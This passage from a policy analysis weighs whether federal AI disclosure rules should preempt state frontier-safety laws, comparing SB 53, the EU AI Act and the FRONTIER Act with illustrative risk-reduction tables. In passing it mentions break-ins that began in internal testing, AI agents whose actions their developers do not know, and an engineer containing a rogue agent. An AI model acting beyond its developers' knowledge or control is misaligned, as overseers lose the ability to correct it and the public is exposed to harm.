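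It may be too soon to call this a failure. In a September poll by AP and NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and a new Congress takes over in January. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because several states had begun aggressively passing AI laws, which put pressure on Congress. Federal preemption of state laws would remove that pressure before the next accident.

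An accident can also hurry Congress into a bad compromise. Legislators who want to respond quickly will look for a bill that can pass, and a disclosure-only bill would probably meet less industry resistance than one with binding duties. If Congress agreed to preempt state laws to get the bill passed, the result could be weaker laws than the states would have passed on their own.

### Four possible futures

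The earlier worked example assumed a 0.3 chance that someone acts in time on a danger that has come to light, which gave a 3.75 percent cut in catastrophic risk. The table changes only that chance, to show how much time and warnings could matter. The figures are still illustrative.

Preempting state laws does less harm if AI progresses quickly, because most new state laws would come too late anyway. It does the most harm if progress is slow and early accidents occur, because states would then have both the time and the motive to pass binding duties. Disclosure also does the most good in that case, so the speed of AI progress does not by itself determine whether it is worth accepting preemption in exchange for disclosure rules.

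| | With warning shots | Without warning shots |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Accidents give officials a reason to read the disclosures, and legislators have years to respond. Chance of timely action: 0.5. Cut in risk: 6.25%. | Reports build up evidence, but few people feel any urgency. Chance of timely action: 0.3. Cut in risk: 3.75%. |
| **Fast takeoff** | Developers may pause, but new laws come too late. Only powers that already exist can help. Chance of timely action: 0.1. Cut in risk: 1.25%. | Outsiders may learn of the danger only after it is too late to act, unless a whistleblower speaks up. Chance of timely action: 0.02. Cut in risk: 0.25%. |

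## When would the trade lower the risk?

Trading state authority for federal disclosure lowers catastrophic risk only if the federal law adds more safety than the states would have provided without it. SB 53 already requires most of what a federal disclosure law would, and developers that sell in Europe must also follow European Union rules.

### What the EU already requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a very wide scale. They must reduce that risk, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also monitor models already on the market and have outside experts test very capable models, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). SB 53 requires neither outside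 testing nor monitoring.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

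The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had recorded and which ones had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter that criticizes the Act's most demanding duties for depending on developers' own declarations and calls for the EU to hire people who can check them.

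It is also unclear how far the Act covers internal testing, where the 2026 break-ins began, and legal experts disagree, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission may soon test the question. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps starting in December.

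The EU's rules reduce what federal disclosure would add, because the largest developers already prepare similar documents for the European Commission. The rules also reduce what a state safety duty would add, because a developer may take the same precautions in the US as it does in Europe. But the Commission can restrict a model only in Europe, so it can't stop a dangerous test in California.

### What a federal law would add

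A federal law would cover the whole country. Most leading developers already have to comply with SB 53, so the wider coverage would matter mainly for their work outside California, where the state's authority over internal use is uncertain.

Under a federal rule, incident notices could also go to officials with access to intelligence. If a developer reported that someone had stolen its model weights, the Commerce Department could ask intelligence agencies whether a foreign government was responsible and which other developers it had targeted. California's Office of Emergency Services can forward a notice to Washington, but it first has to recognize that the notice is important.

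In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues more broadly that federal officials should get involved early. He thinks AI could require serious regulation within ten years, and possibly within two, and he expects the federal government to do most of that work because it has far more money and expertise than any state. A regulator can't build that expertise in a few months, so he wants Congress to start now. A disclosure law would give federal staff some practice, though less than a law that also had them license auditors.

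A federal statute would be less vulnerable than state laws to the Trump administration's lawsuits. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The new version removes many important safety and testing requirements, according to the privacy group EPIC, as reported by Broadband Breakfast. The Federal Trade Commission has asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Neither the lawsuits nor the policy statement would work against an act of Congress.

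However, an administration can leave a federal law unenforced. Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. In the June draft, Rep. Trahan addressed this problem by letting state attorneys general receive developers' confidential reports and share enforcement with the federal attorney general. In an FAQ, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called this "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". Congress could include the same arrangement in a disclosure-only law.

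Finally, a federal law could replace several reporting formats and deadlines with one. A single form would save staff time during an emergency, but states could provide most of that benefit by accepting a federal filing, as SB 53 already allows.

None of these additions looks large. The calculations below assume that together they cut catastrophic risk by 2 percent. In the earlier example, disclosure cut risk by 3.75 percent when half of all danger was visible. Cutting it by another 2 points would require about 77 percent of the danger to be visible, so the assumption is fairly generous to the federal law.

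### The break-even chance

Whether a federal ceiling beats leaving states free depends on four quantities:

- *g*, the cut in risk that federal disclosure adds to what developers already disclose;
- *p*, the chance that a state would put a binding safety duty into force;
- *d*, the cut in risk from that duty;
- *a*, the cut in risk from existing state audits that the ceiling would cancel.

If the ceiling also bars binding duties, it lowers risk only when:

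g > p × d + a

Suppose federal disclosure cuts the risk by a further 2 percent, a state duty would cut it by 10 percent, and no audits are lost. The trade then breaks even if states have a 20 percent chance (2 ÷ 10) of putting a duty into force. If their chance is higher, the ceiling makes a catastrophe more likely.

The earlier estimate was a 35 to 55 percent chance that a duty will be in force by the end of 2029. The next table compares the three outcomes using the midpoint, 45 percent. All the cuts in risk are illustrative and are in addition to what existing disclosure achieves.

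| Outcome | From federal disclosure | From a possible state duty | Total cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law, states free | 0 | 0.45 × 10% = 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Federal disclosure as a ceiling | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Federal disclosure as a floor | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |

The floor does best because it keeps both benefits, but this assumes a federal law would not make state legislators less interested in acting. If they decided Congress had solved the problem, and the chance of a state duty fell from 45 to 25 percent, the floor's total would drop to 4.5 percent, the same as with no federal law.

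### Which input decides the result?

| Assumption changed | *g* | *d* | *a* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 0 | 20% |
| Federal law adds half as much | 1% | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Federal law adds twice as much | 4% | 10% | 0 | 40% |
| State duty is weak | 2% | 4% | 0 | 50% |
| State duty is strong | 2% | 20% | 0 | 10% |
| Ceiling cancels useful audits | 2% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

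The break-even chance rises above 45 percent only if the state duty is weak. Doubling the federal gain to 4 points brings the chance to 40 percent, but that would exceed the total gain from disclosure in the earlier example. The strength of the state duty therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest input to estimate.

In the earlier example, a power to halt dangerous models cut risk by 3.75 points on its own and by about 9.5 points when good auditors told officials where to look. A 10 percent effect is therefore plausible for a state that has capable auditors and acts on their findings. An understaffed state that relied on developers' own reports might see an effect of 4 percent or less.

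Even with a weak duty, losing Illinois's audits could change whether the trade lowers the risk. If the audits cut risk by just 0.2 percent, the break-even chance with a 4 percent duty would fall from 50 to 45 percent, which is the midpoint estimate. Bullock doubts the audits will be very useful. Illinois's act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient with the developers who pay them.

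Fast AI progress strengthens the case for a ceiling. If half of the danger came before a state duty could take effect, a duty that would otherwise cut the risk by 10 percent would cut it by only 5 percent, and the break-even chance would rise to 40 percent. The federal law would also have to take effect promptly to achieve its full 2 percent reduction.

The trade is also more likely to lower the risk if the ceiling has an expiry date. Suppose risk is spread evenly over ten years and the ceiling delays state duties by three. The expected loss is then three-tenths of 4.5 percent, or 1.35 percent, which is less than the 2 percent gained. But the danger may be concentrated in those three years. Keith reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia objected at a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If models' time horizons kept doubling every four months, those horizons would grow 512-fold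 in three years. Congress could also renew the ceiling.

These figures assume that the ceiling bars binding duties. A ceiling that covered only disclosure would leave the states' other powers alone and come close to the floor's 6.5 percent. The FRONTIER Act's wording is less clear. If there were a 50 percent chance that a court would read such a clause to bar binding duties, the expected loss would be 2.25 percent, slightly more than the gain. Congress can therefore change the result more by rewriting that clause than by requiring longer model reports.

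### Bullock's case against the June draft

Bullock also opposed the June draft because of the breadth of its preemption. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative" as written. He approved of its audits and of letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks and model reports. Under SB 53, by contrast, he notes that xAI can comply with a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

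He objected to the clause barring states from "specifically regulating" AI development. He expects courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which Congress had barred states from issuing. A state ban on releasing an unsafe model might be displaced for the same reason if developers could comply only by changing how they trained it.

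Bullock worries less about losing the existing state frontier laws than about losing the ones states would pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the danger became harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he fears that the draft would lock in a framework that was good in 2026 but inadequate later. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which federal disclosure and audit rules replace only the states' disclosure and audit rules.

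His view of state capacity is hard to reconcile with this. If states can't run a competent audit program, the safety duties they impose in the future may also be weak. That is the one assumption that favors a federal ceiling. He can reply that a weak state law still gives Congress a model to copy and a reason to act. His verdict also covers more than catastrophic risk, because the draft would have displaced state laws on child safety and other subjects.

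In July, after the sponsors narrowed the preemption and strengthened the audits, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That praise doesn't extend to a disclosure-only law, which would lack audits and so give up much of what he liked about the June draft. If such a law kept the draft's broad preemption, his argument against it would be stronger than his argument against the draft.

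### The case for one rulebook

Technology companies mainly want the same rules in every state. The trade groups BSA and ITI supported the June draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, says the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". He warns that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties. For example, some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict keeping the information this requires. Small companies might leave a state rather than pay to comply.

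CCIA's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate based on CCIA's own assumptions.

This argument is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for frontier safety. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind. The large developers with the heaviest frontier duties can afford to comply, and the three state laws are similar. Alan Butler of EPIC points out that courts can already resolve a direct conflict between state and federal rules. Conflicts between states would remain, but a developer facing two deadlines can usually satisfy both by meeting the shorter one.

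Uniformity has some safety value. An engineer containing a rogue agent should not have to report the incident to three governments in three formats. A common federal form would solve that problem and still let states require shutdown procedures.

### Is a modest federal law better than none?

Supporters of a modest law can point out that Congress has passed nothing and may not pass anything stronger soon. Saxena reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and third-party auditing, so this part of the debate could move quickly. A disclosure-only law could give federal officials a legal foundation to build on after the next accident.

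Federal officials can still intervene without a new law. The June export-control directive against Anthropic forced the company to withdraw a model from the public. Bullock thinks officials will keep improvising like this unless Congress gives them a proper framework. But disclosure alone would not solve that problem, because officials would have more information and still no clear power to act on it.

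Comparing a disclosure-only federal law with no law is also misleading when the federal law preempts the states, because three states already have frontier laws. That such a law is better than none is a good reason for a federal floor, but not for stopping states from going further.

### Why a floor is harder to pass

A federal floor is better for safety than a ceiling because it leaves stricter state laws in force, but this also gives industry less reason to support it. Developers would take on federal duties and gain a common form, but only a ceiling would protect them from a release ban in California.

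Democrats will have at least 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Unless they change the Senate's rules, they will need a few Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Industry support would help them win those votes and avoid a veto. On 1 December, none of the three panelists at Keith's event predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

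If the base figures are right, that difficulty doesn't justify settling for a ceiling, because a ceiling cuts risk by 2 percent and leaving states free cuts it by 4.5 percent. The choice is closer if a state duty would be worth only 4 percent. Leaving states free would then cut risk by 1.8 percent, a ceiling by 2 percent and a floor by 3.8 percent. Holding out for a floor would still be better than accepting a ceiling if the floor had more than a 10 percent chance of passing.

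Congress could offer industry a middle option that preempts only state disclosure forms and deadlines, starting when the federal system is ready. The law would expressly leave audits and binding duties to the states. Companies would file one set of disclosure paperwork. States would lose the power to improve incident definitions, so a federal agency would need the power to revise them quickly.
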